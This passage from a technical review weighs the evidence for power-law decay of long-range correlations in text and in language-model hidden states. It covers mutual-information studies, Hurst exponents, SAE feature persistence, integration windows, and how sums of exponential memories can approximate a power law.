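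This might also explain the French poems. In a collection that mixes poetry and prose, two characters in the same poem both come from text with frequent line breaks and capitals, so the mixture alone creates long-range information.

Scheibner and colleagues discuss a related alternative, in which all the words of a document depend on one hidden variable, such as its topic, and otherwise interact only locally. They have evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Using four language models, they measured the average number of bits needed to encode the next character given the previous N characters. If a document consisted of local patterns and one topic, the topic would soon become clear, and more context would stop helping. On C4, the number of bits kept falling as N increased to about 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. A single hidden variable would fit this result only if text on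 a known topic were extremely predictable, at less than half a bit per character.

The benefit of more context seemed to reach a real plateau for poems but not for web pages or Wikipedia. Scheibner and colleagues caution that such differences could reflect the models' training data as well as the texts themselves.

### Does a tree explain the power law?

Lin and Tegmark showed that a tree can produce a power law, but other processes might produce one too. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested the tree explanation on the syntax of single sentences, which linguists have already analysed as trees. They mainly used about a million Wall Street Journal sentences with full grammatical analyses. They reduced the grammatical labels to eleven categories, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, so that each pair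 of labels would occur often enough to count.

The mutual information between parts of speech fell roughly as a power law with the distance in words. A power law fit better than an exponential, with a misfit of 0.26 compared with 0.98. Small-sample bias is unlikely to explain the result, because the estimates stabilized as the sample grew and several other estimators gave similar values. Wikipedia sentences and a Japanese collection showed a similar pattern, apart from unexplained rises at the longest distances.

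The trees, however, lacked both properties that the explanation requires. Dependence also followed a power law in the number of steps through the tree, rather than falling exponentially. Distance in words grew as the number of steps to the power 0.72, which is slower than linear growth, rather than exponentially as in the balanced tree above. English sentences mostly branch to the right, so their trees look more like a long staircase than a balanced tree. If dependence did fall exponentially with the number of steps along such a staircase, it would fall at least exponentially with distance in words.

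The theory also assumes that the contents of two phrases are independent once we know their labels. But Nakaishi and colleagues found that knowing what is inside one noun phrase helps to predict what is inside another, even when the two are far apart in the tree.

These results rule out the usual explanation for power laws within sentences, but a larger tree of chapters, sections and paragraphs could still produce power laws. Such a tree would be more relevant to slow features, which mostly seem to track topics. Nakaishi and colleagues could not test this possibility because existing collections of text annotated for discourse structure are too small.

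Physicists have another explanation for power laws. Many systems show them at a critical point, an exact setting between order and disorder, and some researchers have suggested that text is near such a point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, asked whether tree-structured languages must be tuned to a critical point to show power laws. They built artificial languages of up to 1,024 tokens on perfectly regular trees and computed the exact probability of each next token. They then generated text at different temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate.

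In their main experiment, a power law fitted better than an exponential at every temperature they tried. The exponent rose smoothly with temperature, with no sign that any one temperature was special. At high temperatures, though, the mutual information soon fell to the level of the sampling noise, leaving as few as three levels of the tree to fit. The result suggests that correlations in a language with a regular tree follow a power law without fine tuning. It does not show that English has such a tree, and a power law in English is not evidence of one.

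### Surprise and the Hurst exponent

Correlations can also appear in how predictable a text is. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2 to compute the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability given everything before it, over roughly the first 2,000 tokens of long documents from eight parts of the Pile.

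Next they added up the deviations from average surprise along each document and measured the range of this running total, from lowest to highest, relative to the size of a typical deviation. If surprises are independent, the range grows as the square root of the document's length. If difficult stretches tend to follow one another, it grows faster, as the length to a power H greater than 0.5. H is called the Hurst exponent, and a value of 0.5 means no lasting memory.

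The median Hurst exponent (H) was 0.70, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Computer code scored highest, at 0.79, followed by Wikipedia at 0.74, and biomedical papers scored 0.65. Mathematics exercises scored 0.50, which makes sense because each document is a string of unrelated questions. If autocorrelation decays as a power law with exponent β, then H = 1 − β/2, so an H of 0.70 corresponds to β = 0.6.

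Another measurement in the same paper casts doubt on this figure. The Joseph exponent describes how the typical change in the running total grows with the length of the stretch. By the paper's formulas, a long-memory process with H = 0.70 should also have a Joseph exponent of about 0.70. The measured value was 0.49, almost exactly what independent surprises would give.

| Text | Hurst exponent | Joseph exponent | Difference |
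|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Court opinions | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The difference is always about 0.2, except for code. Because it hardly depends on the text, it looks more like an offset in one of the methods than a fact about language. Drift in the data could contribute, since surprisal declines as a model processes more of a document, and a steady decline can widen the range without any lasting correlation.

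Short documents make the estimates even less reliable. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, compared human and machine-written texts after cutting them to 400 tokens. They warn that their exponents differ from the earlier ones because the texts are shorter and the range of scales is narrower, and they use the exponents only to compare one kind of text with another. The Hurst exponent seems useful for such comparisons, but a value of 0.70 is weak evidence for a particular power law.

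It also measures correlations in how hard the text is to predict, rather than how long a topic persists. PaLM 2 uses all the preceding text to make each prediction, so a subject that continues for 2,000 tokens soon stops being surprising.

### Pairs of words and blocks of text

The mutual information discussed so far is between two symbols. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) argue in *L²M* that this is a poor measure of long-range dependence, and instead measure the mutual information between the first and second halves of a passage. They expect this block information to grow as a power of L, the number of tokens in the passage. The idea goes back to Wolfgang Hilberg, who in 1990 estimated an exponent of about 0.5 from passages of up to 100 characters.

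Almost no half-passage occurs twice, so counting occurrences can't measure how strongly the two halves of a passage are correlated. Chen and colleagues instead used Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B to compare the probability of the second half with and without the first. As a check, they also paired first halves with second halves from other passages. With both methods, the correlation showed clear power-law growth over thousands of tokens, in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia.

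The growth looks better established than the value of its exponent. Later estimates of the exponent include 0.95, from compressing very long texts, and 0.82, from a method whose results violated a basic inequality of information theory. Chen and colleagues think their own methods probably underestimate the exponent.

The mutual information between two words can behave differently from the mutual information between two blocks of text. If each document has one of 1,024 equally likely topics, and its words depend on the topic but are otherwise independent, then two words from the same document are equally related at any distance, so the information between them never decays. But the first half of a document provides no information about the second half beyond the topic, which is at most 10 bits, so the information between the halves stops growing once they are long enough to make the topic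 clear.

Measurements on pairs of symbols can also miss dependence completely. If a third symbol records whether two coin flips agree, any two of the three are independent, yet any two determine the third. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of distributions with the same power-law decay between pairs. The block information grew as a power of the length in one family, but only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

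Block information determines how much a language model must carry forward to predict well, and Chen and colleagues use it to argue that a model's memory has to grow with the length of the text. A Persistent SAE needs to retain less, because the language model already carries that information forward. For a single feature with its own fading average, the relevant relationship is between activity at pairs of tokens.

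### Which parts of the claim hold up

Halving the mutual information exponents puts the pairwise measurements on a common scale. The last column shows how much of the correlation would remain each time the lag doubles.

| What the researchers compared | Text | β | Left after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters (Scheibner and colleagues) | Web pages, up to thousands of characters | 0.06 | 96% |
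| Word vectors (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov) | English books, typical value | about 0.2 | 87% |
| Word vectors averaged over 200 words (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov) | *Don Quixote* in five languages, 200 to 4,000 words | 0.64 to 0.83 | 56–64% |
| Surprise, from the Hurst exponent (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | Eight kinds of text, up to about 2,000 tokens | 0.6 | 66% |

The exponents differ by more than a factor of ten, so there is no single power law of language. Some variation is natural, since correlations in letters, topics and difficulty need not decay at the same rate. But the two results for word vectors are harder to reconcile. If one power law held at all lags, averaging over 200 words would hardly change its exponent at much longer lags. The decay may really become steeper at long lags. Subtracting the average of the whole text may also contribute, because it forces negative correlations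 to balance the positive ones at short lags, which lowers the measured correlations at long lags.

The comparisons that favour a power law are also limited because Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, like Nakaishi and colleagues, mainly tested it against a single exponential. A single exponential has only one timescale, while text has structure at the scales of at least phrases, sentences and topics. Its worse fit is good evidence that one timescale isn't enough, but a sum of a few exponentials might fit as well as the power law does.

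The evidence that correlations decay slowly is much stronger than the evidence that they follow a power law. Slow decay appears in parts of speech within sentences, in characters across thousands of positions on web pages, and in words across tens of thousands of positions in books. The studies that found it use different statistics, and the best of them checked for small-sample bias. The exceptions also make sense. Correlations span shorter distances in a text that changes subject often, such as a newspaper, and there is little sign of them in a list of unrelated exercises.

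The Persistent SAE is trained on 256-token sequences, which are about 1,200 characters long at the 4.8 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues report for one model on C4. Correlations decay slowly over most of this range in both web pages and Wikipedia, so slow decay is present in the tool's training data. Whether the decay follows a true power law matters mainly at longer distances, where web pages and Wikipedia begin to differ.

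## Do the hidden states of language models show the same slow decay?

An SAE takes a model's hidden states as input, and these may not show slow decay even if the text does. A model might stop representing a topic as soon as the topic no longer helps predict the next word, or it might keep representing it in every hidden state until the document ends.

Some studies of this question measure how similar hidden states are at different positions. Others edit an early part of the text and measure how much the later hidden states or predictions change. The two methods can give different results. In a long article about cosmology, two hidden states 500 tokens apart will be similar, but deleting one early sentence may barely affect the later state, because the rest of the article is about cosmology too.

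### What remains after a feature is active

Before building their exponential-memory tool, Luo and colleagues checked whether ordinary SAE features leave lasting traces in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used the projection p of each hidden state onto a feature's direction, which measures how far the state points that way. They then defined the feature's empirical persistence at lag τ as

$$R(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+\tau}\mid \text{active at }t\right]-\mathbb{E}[p]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t}\mid \text{active at }t\right]-\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

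Suppose the projection averages 2 over all tokens and 12 where the feature is active. If it averages 6 at the tokens 16 positions later, then R(16) is (6 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.4. The feature doesn't have to be active at those later tokens.

Luo and colleagues computed R at lags of 1, 4, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, in documents cut to at most 1,024 tokens. They kept only features that were active at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable occasions at every lag, so features for rare topics are probably missing. As a control, they joined whole sentences from different documents, so that neighbouring sentences were about different things.

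Median persistence fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 in shuffled text. At lag 64, this leaves 26 per cent of the original rise in natural documents and 2 or 3 per cent in shuffled ones. The result was similar for two kinds of SAE, so hidden states carry document-level information for hundreds of tokens.

Luo and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence for a power law, because the paper reports exponents without comparing the power law to an exponential and doesn't fit curves to individual features. The control also shows that an exponent alone is little evidence of a power law. In the shuffled text, a sentence has no real connection to the next one, so there is no reason to expect a power law beyond the length of a sentence. The fit still gives an exponent, because an exponent summarises how quickly a curve falls, whatever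 the curve's true shape.

A tool may also gain little from remembering the past, even when the hidden states decay slowly. Luo and colleagues took the reconstructions of an ordinary SAE and added each feature's activation from an earlier token, scaled by a weight fitted for that feature. On Pythia, with a BatchTopK SAE, this removed 0.89 per cent of the reconstruction error at lag 1 and 0.22 per cent at lag 32. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40 per cent at lag 1 and only 0.02 per cent by lag 16. The current hidden state already contains most of what persists, which fits the short memories the Persistent SAE learned.

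### Deeper layers have longer correlations

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the autocorrelation of whole hidden states, without choosing any features first. They compared the last token of each text sample with earlier tokens in every layer of five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation fell within a few tokens. Deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at every lag, and in the deepest, the curve flattened into a tail that extended across the whole sample. Pythia-160M followed this pattern least closely, and the curves for its layers crossed in places.

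To explain this growth, Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the run lengths of SAE features, meaning the number of consecutive tokens on which a feature is active. For each layer, they averaged the run lengths of each of the 1,000 most active features and summed the layer's autocorrelation over all lags. Layers with longer runs tended to have larger sums, with the correlation between the median run length and the sum ranging from 0.50 for Pythia-160M on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to 0.93 for Gemma 2 9B on the Pile. However, both quantities tend to rise with depth, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither affected the other.

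The runs are also too short to explain the long tail directly. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean run length rises from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to only 1.8. The runs are short partly because of the SAE, since a weakly active feature can drop below the threshold for one token and then return. Ignoring these one-token gaps lengthened the mean run by 21 to 35 per cent, depending on the model. Even then, fewer than 1 per cent of the features in any layer had a mean run longer than 25 tokens. If two hidden states 100 tokens apart share a feature, that feature has almost always switched off and on again in between.

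### A constant shared by the whole sequence

A feature can create correlations at every lag without any memory. Suppose half of all documents are about cosmology, and a cosmology feature is active on a random 40 per cent of their tokens and never in other documents. It is then active on 20 per cent of all tokens, so two unrelated tokens both activate it 4 per cent of the time. Two tokens from the same document both activate it 16 per cent of the time in cosmology documents and never in the others, which averages to 8 per cent. The excess of 4 percentage points is the same at lag 5 and at lag 500.

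Cagnetta and Acevedo tested for this by randomly reordering the hidden states within each sequence, which preserves how often each feature is active but destroys the timing. On Gemma 2 2B, the autocorrelation no longer fell with the lag but stayed at a plateau, which was higher in deeper layers. The plateau's height is almost exactly the average squared length of a sequence's mean hidden state.

When they subtracted each sequence's mean from its hidden states, the plateau disappeared. They conclude that the flat tail in the deepest layers is an offset that all the tokens in a sequence share, rather than a slow decay. The offset may still be meaningful, since every token might share information about the document's topic.

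Run lengths, however, do depend on the order of the tokens. After the reordering, the mean run length in Gemma 2 2B stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every depth instead of growing to 1.8. With the offset removed, the total autocorrelation rose through the first half of each network and then levelled off. Its correlation with the median run length ranged from 0.67 to 0.88 across the five models and two collections of text. This is better evidence for a link than the original correlation, because the two quantities now also level off at similar depths.

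The offset also complicates the exponent of 0.32. Luo and colleagues subtract a feature's average over all documents, so a rise that lasts through one whole document counts as persistence. Their control mixes sentences from different documents, which removes both the shared offset and any long-range order, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

The table shows how much a constant offset could matter. The second curve falls as quickly as the one for the shuffled text, with an exponent of 0.9, but the offset makes it level off at 13 per cent.

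| Lag (tokens) | Power law, β = 0.32 | Faster power law (β = 0.9) plus a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A straight line fitted to the second curve on logarithmic axes, at the eight lags Luo and colleagues used, gives an exponent of 0.31. The exponent alone therefore can't distinguish slow decay from fast decay with an offset. The two curves differ a lot between lags 4 and 64, so a fit that included an offset could distinguish them.

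Subtracting the mean can also mislead in the other direction. Cagnetta and Acevedo used samples of roughly 150 to 225 tokens for the run lengths. In a 200-token sample, subtracting the mean would make a pure power law with β = 0.32 reach zero at around lag 55, even though it contains no constant offset. A topic that lasts 2,000 tokens looks constant in a sample this short, so telling an offset from a very slow decay requires much longer samples. Lubana and colleagues found that the autocorrelation of hidden states also depends on the position in the text, which makes any single curve harder to interpret.

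### Removing features from the recorded states

Cagnetta and Acevedo also measured how much of the similarity comes from persistent features. For each model, they took the deepest layer with an available SAE and selected long runs of its most persistent features. For each run, they subtracted the feature's direction from every hidden state except the last, then recomputed the similarity between the earlier states and the last. The table gives the reduction in average similarity on the Pile.

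| Model | One persistent feature removed | Three removed | All active features removed | One short-lived feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 18.0% | 43.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 0.2% |

A share of 3 to 12 per cent of the similarity is substantial for a single direction in a hidden state with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But the comparison with short-lived features is not entirely fair, because removing a smaller component would have less effect anyway. When Cagnetta and Acevedo checked Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, the persistent feature typically made up 1.2 per cent of the hidden state's squared length, and the short-lived one 0.29 per cent.

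The experiment also doesn't show that persistent features influence later computation. Cagnetta and Acevedo edited recorded hidden states and recalculated a dot product, without rerunning the model on the edited states. The percentages therefore describe which directions contribute to the similarity. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave the relation between correlations and the response to a change for future work.

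### A language with a known hierarchy

In natural text, nobody knows exactly which hidden variables a model should track, so Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small transformer on an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Like Lin and Tegmark's grammar, it generates text by repeatedly replacing symbols, and five rounds turn one symbol into a sentence of 32 tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol has eight fixed replacement rules. No pair of symbols can come from two different parents, so a reader who has seen a complete block of tokens can work out the hidden symbol that produced it.

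The transformer had five layers and learned to predict the language almost perfectly. Cagnetta and Acevedo then used regression to find which hidden symbols each hidden state encodes. The model typically starts to encode a symbol after reading the whole block of tokens below it. It can then keep the symbol until the next larger block ends, when the larger block's symbol replaces it.

In layer 3, for instance, the symbol behind tokens 1 to 4 accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the hidden state at token 4. This share falls to 70, 36 and 16 per cent over the next three tokens, as other information takes up more of the state. The model drops the symbol at token 8, when the block of eight is complete.

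This explains the shape of the autocorrelation, which Cagnetta and Acevedo measured backwards from token 31, the last one the model reads. Three complete blocks matter most there.

| Block behind the hidden symbol | Token where the model first encodes it | Lags where it adds similarity to token 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 29–30 | 30 | 1 |
| Tokens 25–28 | 28 | 1–3 |
| Tokens 17–24 | 24 | 1–7 |

The autocorrelation falls in steps. In layer 4, one step covers lags 1 to 3 and another covers lags 4 to 7. The autocorrelation drops by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4, and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. The three hidden symbols alone account for 32 to 52 per cent of the measured autocorrelation on the first step and 74 to 83 per cent on the second. Most of the rest comes from parts of the hidden state that the regression can't assign to a single symbol.

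A power law can run through the steps of a staircase, although the staircase itself is neither a smooth power law nor a smooth exponential. In an earlier study of the same language, *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), Cagnetta and Wyart derived the exponent for correlations between tokens. As in Lin and Tegmark's tree, each doubling of the distance divides the correlation by a constant factor, which here is the number of rules per symbol. With eight rules, this gives β = log 8/log 2 = 3. Correlations in natural text decay far more slowly, so the artificial language models the mechanism of the decay but not its rate.

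The steps are visible partly because every sentence has the same block boundaries and every measurement starts at token 31. Sentences and sections in natural text vary in length, so averaging over documents would blur the steps into a smooth curve. A smooth average could therefore come from features that each hold their value for a while and then stop abruptly. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested one grammar with one training run, so their results don't show that features in models trained on natural text behave this way.

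A flat tail by itself doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about topics. Before training, the transformer already had a positive autocorrelation that didn't depend on the lag, because untrained attention averages everything before each token almost equally. Training removed this flat component. The steps of the staircase then appeared at longer and longer lags, each after the model had learned the corresponding hidden symbols.

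### Changing one word

The studies discussed so far measure similarity, but Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured influence. They fed GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, sequences of 600 words, replaced a single word with another plausible one, and recorded how much each number in the later hidden states changed. The average change at each distance from the replaced word is called the integration window.

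They compared several mathematical forms on data that they had not used for fitting. The best fit in every layer was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

Here Δ is the distance in words, and c is the weight of the power law. The median c rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, so the exponential term kept most of the weight at short distances even in deep layers. Both terms decayed more slowly in deeper layers. The power law's exponent, a, fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12, and the exponential's decay rate, b, fell from 4.4 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 6. In LLaMA, a larger model from Meta, the change across layers came mainly from c.

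Skrill and Norman-Haignere describe this as a partial transition from exponential to power-law windows. The transition is smaller at long distances, because the exponential term fades within a few words. Even with b at 0.70, it halves with every word and falls to about a thousandth after ten. A power law with a weight of 0.108 and an exponent of 1 would contribute about 0.01 there, more than ten times as much. So even in early layers, nearly all the influence beyond a dozen words comes from the power-law term, and deeper layers mainly have more of it.

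Skrill and Norman-Haignere's fits are the most direct evidence of power-law behaviour inside a language model. They fitted each number in the hidden state separately, so the slow tail is not just a result of averaging over many of them. But each number combines many features, which may have different timescales. The fits also minimised squared error, which gives the large changes at short distances much more weight than the tail. The mixture's success is therefore stronger evidence against a single exponential than for an exact power-law tail.

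An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows, apart from a spike at the replaced word itself. Cagnetta and Acevedo likewise found a flat autocorrelation in an untrained transformer. Training therefore makes distant words less influential than nearby ones.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere also found that the windows depend on sentence boundaries. They joined 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters, then compared a replaced word's effect within its own sentence with its effect at the same distance across the boundary. The boundary made almost no difference in early layers, but it reduced the word's influence in later ones. The reduction grew from 0.003 in the first layer to 0.074 in the last. Sentences of 8 and 36 words gave similar results.

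This drop resembles a step in the staircase. If part of a word's influence ends with its sentence, the smooth window is partly an average over sentences that end at different distances. However, the drop was no larger at paragraph boundaries than at other sentence boundaries, as it should be under a full hierarchy. This test was weak because the paragraphs came from ChatGPT and did not always change topic.

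### Revealing more context

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests newer models than GPT-2, using Llama-3.1-8B and checking the pattern on Mistral-7B. It measures the influence of earlier text on the models' predictions, not on their hidden states.

Barenholtz took a 30-token passage from the middle of each document and gave the model the text before it, doubling the length at each step up to 1,024 tokens. At each step, he recorded how much the added text reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the passage. He then repeated the measurement with the preceding tokens shuffled and subtracted that reduction from the first. For example, if extending the context from 256 to 512 tokens lowers perplexity by 0.5 with the tokens in order and by 0.1 with them shuffled, the benefit of order is 0.4, or about 0.0016 for each of the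 256 added tokens.

This benefit per token fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance in ten collections of writing and speech. The exponents averaged 1.04, so each doubling of the context added about the same total benefit. Barenholtz compared five mathematical forms and found that the power law fitted better than a pure exponential in all ten collections and was the best of the five in eight. The curves for Japanese literature and spontaneous English speech bent slightly downwards, and other slow-decaying forms fitted them a little better.

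The comparison is more thorough than most, but each curve has only seven points because the fits start at a distance of ten tokens and the context doubles at every step. The calculation can also produce a power law where there is no long-range structure. On sequences of random tokens, the raw reduction in perplexity followed apparent power laws with exponents of about 1.3. The final measure, which subtracts the scrambled version, stayed near zero on these sequences, so the result depends on that subtraction.

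When Barenholtz scrambled only a distant stretch and left the nearer text intact, the effect fell more steeply, with an exponent near 1.3, and a curve that bends downwards usually fitted better than a power law. Word order within a passage matters less as the passage gets more distant, while its content continues to help as part of the longer context. This pattern seems closer to a topic feature, which also doesn't depend on exact word order. But the main measure deliberately subtracts the benefit of having the right words in any order, so it may miss much of what a topic feature tracks.

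The exponent of 1.04 can't be compared directly with the 0.32 from empirical persistence, because the first describes the extra benefit of another token of context and the second describes how similar the hidden state remains to its earlier value. A model can keep a topic in its hidden states for hundreds of tokens while each additional sentence about that topic improves its predictions less and less.

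### Which results test for a power law

The measurements differ both in what they mean and in whether they compare a power law with anything else.

| Measurement | Correlation or influence | Test of the shape in natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical persistence (Luo and colleagues) | Correlation | Power law fitted, with no reported comparison |
| Autocorrelation of layers (Cagnetta and Acevedo) | Correlation | No test for a power law |
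| Integration windows (Skrill and Norman-Haignere) | Influence on hidden states | Several forms compared; a mixture fits best |
| Benefit of more context (Barenholtz) | Influence on predictions | Five forms compared; a power law usually fits best |

The two studies that compare mathematical forms of decay both measure influence, while the Persistent SAE averages activations whose statistics depend on correlation. The best tests for a power law therefore measure a different quantity from the one the exponential memory has to summarise.

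*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard test for long memory to hidden states, but over a very short range. It divides the running total of each signal into windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, removes a straight-line trend from each window, and estimates a Hurst exponent from how the remaining fluctuations grow with window size. An exponential process with a time constant of 18 tokens would also give a value well above 0.5 over these windows, because its memory covers most of their length. Distinguishing it from a power law would require windows many times longer than the time constant.

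Researchers could settle the question for individual SAE features by measuring each feature's persistence in documents of several thousand tokens and fitting both an exponential and a power law, allowing each curve to level off at a constant. If most features followed exponentials with different time constants, one λ per feature might be enough, even though the median over all features looked like a power law. If many features followed power laws themselves, no single λ could match any of them over a long range of lags.

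## Can many exponential memories add up to a power law?

A single exponential cannot follow a power law from lag 1 to lag 512, but a sum of several can, so the tool itself can have long memory. An exponential average can also pass on slow correlations already present in its input, the model's hidden states. These are the two best defences of exponential tools.

### Building a power law from exponentials

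Suppose many memories fade at different rates. By lag 10, those with time constants of 1 or 2 tokens have almost vanished, and by lag 100, those with time constants of about 10 have gone too. The memories that remain are the slower ones, so the total falls more and more slowly.

With the right weights, the total is exactly a power law. Write each exponential as e^(−sτ), where the rate s is one divided by the time constant, so that λ = e^(−s). Then give each rate the weight s^(β−1) and add up over all rates:

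$$\int_0^\infty s^{\beta-1}e^{-s\tau}\,ds=\Gamma(\beta)\,\tau^{-\beta}$$

We can check this by substituting u = sτ. The weight s^(β−1) ds becomes τ^(−β) u^(β−1) du, so the factor τ^(−β) moves outside the integral. The remaining integral, of u^(β−1)e^(−u), doesn't depend on τ. It is the gamma function of β, which is about 2.8 for β = 0.32.

The formula uses infinitely many exponentials, but a few can approximate a power law over a limited range. *Exponential Sum Approximations for $t^{-\beta}$* (McLean, 2016) describes a method by Beylkin and Monzón in which each exponential's rate s is a fixed multiple of the last, and its weight is proportional to s^β. The sum then oscillates around the power law, and the size of the oscillation is a constant percentage of the power law's value. If β is 0.32 and neighbouring rates differ by a factor of 8, the error is at most about 1.3 per cent.

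Approximating a power law over lags from 1 to 512 tokens takes five exponentials. Four have time constants of 1, 8, 64 and 512 tokens. The fifth, with a time constant of about 7,900 tokens, replaces all the slower ones. The table shows what each contributes.

| Lag | 1 token | 8 tokens | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 7,900 tokens | Sum | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.337 | 0.194 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
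| 4 | 0.014 | 0.232 | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.637 | 0.642 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.409 | 0.412 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.106 | 0.268 | 0.264 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| 512 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.136 |

No measurement of language is precise enough to tell the last two columns apart. Greater precision takes more terms. McLean used 102 exponentials to cover lags spanning seven powers of ten with an error of about one part in a hundred million, then merged the slow ones to leave 43. Models with far fewer terms are common in finance, where volatility also has a long memory. *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* mentions models with 5 and 12 terms.

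The fifth exponential has λ = 0.99987, above the Persistent SAE's cap of 0.999, but the cap would cause a serious gap only over thousands of tokens. Under the cap, every memory decays by at least 0.1 per cent per token, while the power law falls more slowly than that beyond lag 320. A sum of capped exponentials that matches the power law at lag 320 would therefore be at least 4 per cent too low by lag 512.

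A Persistent SAE could not build this sum within one feature, because each feature has only one λ. It would need five features with nearly the same direction, all active on the same tokens, which would take up a quarter of the average budget of 20 activations. The tool also multiplies each new activation by 1 − λ, so the slowest feature's activation would have to be about 700 times as strong as the fastest one's to leave the trace in the table after a single token. Repeated weaker activations could also build up a slow state, but only for something that recurs in the text.

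### Sums of simple time series

The sum could also occur across the dictionary, because the decoder adds hundreds of states with different λ values. Economists see a similar effect when they add up many households or firms. Clive Granger showed in *Long Memory Relationships and the Aggregation of Dynamic Models* (1980) that a sum of simple series can have a long memory. Haldrup and Vera-Valdés describe the best-known case in *Long Memory, Fractional Integration, and Cross-Sectional Aggregation* (2015), where each series keeps a fixed share of its previous value and adds something new. Zaffaroni (2002) notes that the long memory is a property of the limit as the number of series goes to infinity.

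A persistent state has the same update rule as Granger's series, except for the SAE's factor of 1 − λ. Granger's slow series vary the most and so dominate the total at long lags, but this factor reverses that. If activations were independent from token to token and equally strong for all features, a state's variance would be proportional to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 for λ = 0.14 but only 0.005 for λ = 0.99. The autocovariance of the total (its autocorrelation before rescaling) would then eventually fall faster than 1/τ, whatever the mix of λ values. So a decay as slow as β = 0.32 cannot come from the averaging alone. Slow features would need much stronger activations, or the activations would need long-range correlations.

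### A recurrent network with a spread of timescales

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) tried the mixture idea directly in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, using long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the standard language models before transformers. An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries forward a list of numbers called the cell state, one per unit. A forget gate sets what share of each number to keep. If the gate's value is steady, the number fades exponentially, so each unit has a time constant, much like a Persistent SAE feature.

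Mahto and colleagues asked how these time constants should be distributed for the average memory to follow a power law. The integral above gives too much weight to extremely fast rates, because a power law is infinite at lag 0. They replaced τ with τ + 1, which removes the problem:

$$(\tau+1)^{-\beta}=\int_0^\infty \frac{s^{\beta-1}e^{-s}}{\Gamma(\beta)}\;e^{-s\tau}\,ds$$

The fraction is now a proper probability distribution over rates, the gamma distribution. The corresponding distribution of time constants is the inverse gamma.

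They then trained an LSTM on about 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text, and estimated each unit's time constant from its average forget gate. An inverse gamma distribution with β = 1.4 fitted best. A network trained on artificial text, in which each word depended only on the one before, had a narrow cluster of time constants. The contrast shows that real text leads a network to learn a range of timescales, but it is weaker evidence for the inverse gamma, since the only alternative they fitted was a narrow peak.

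More than 90 per cent of the time constants in the trained network were below 10 words. Mahto and colleagues suspected that training favours short memories, so they built a second network with fixed time constants. The time constants in the middle of its three layers followed an inverse gamma distribution with β = 0.56, a value they picked after trying several. About 80 per cent of that layer's time constants were below 20 words, and the rest ranged into the thousands.

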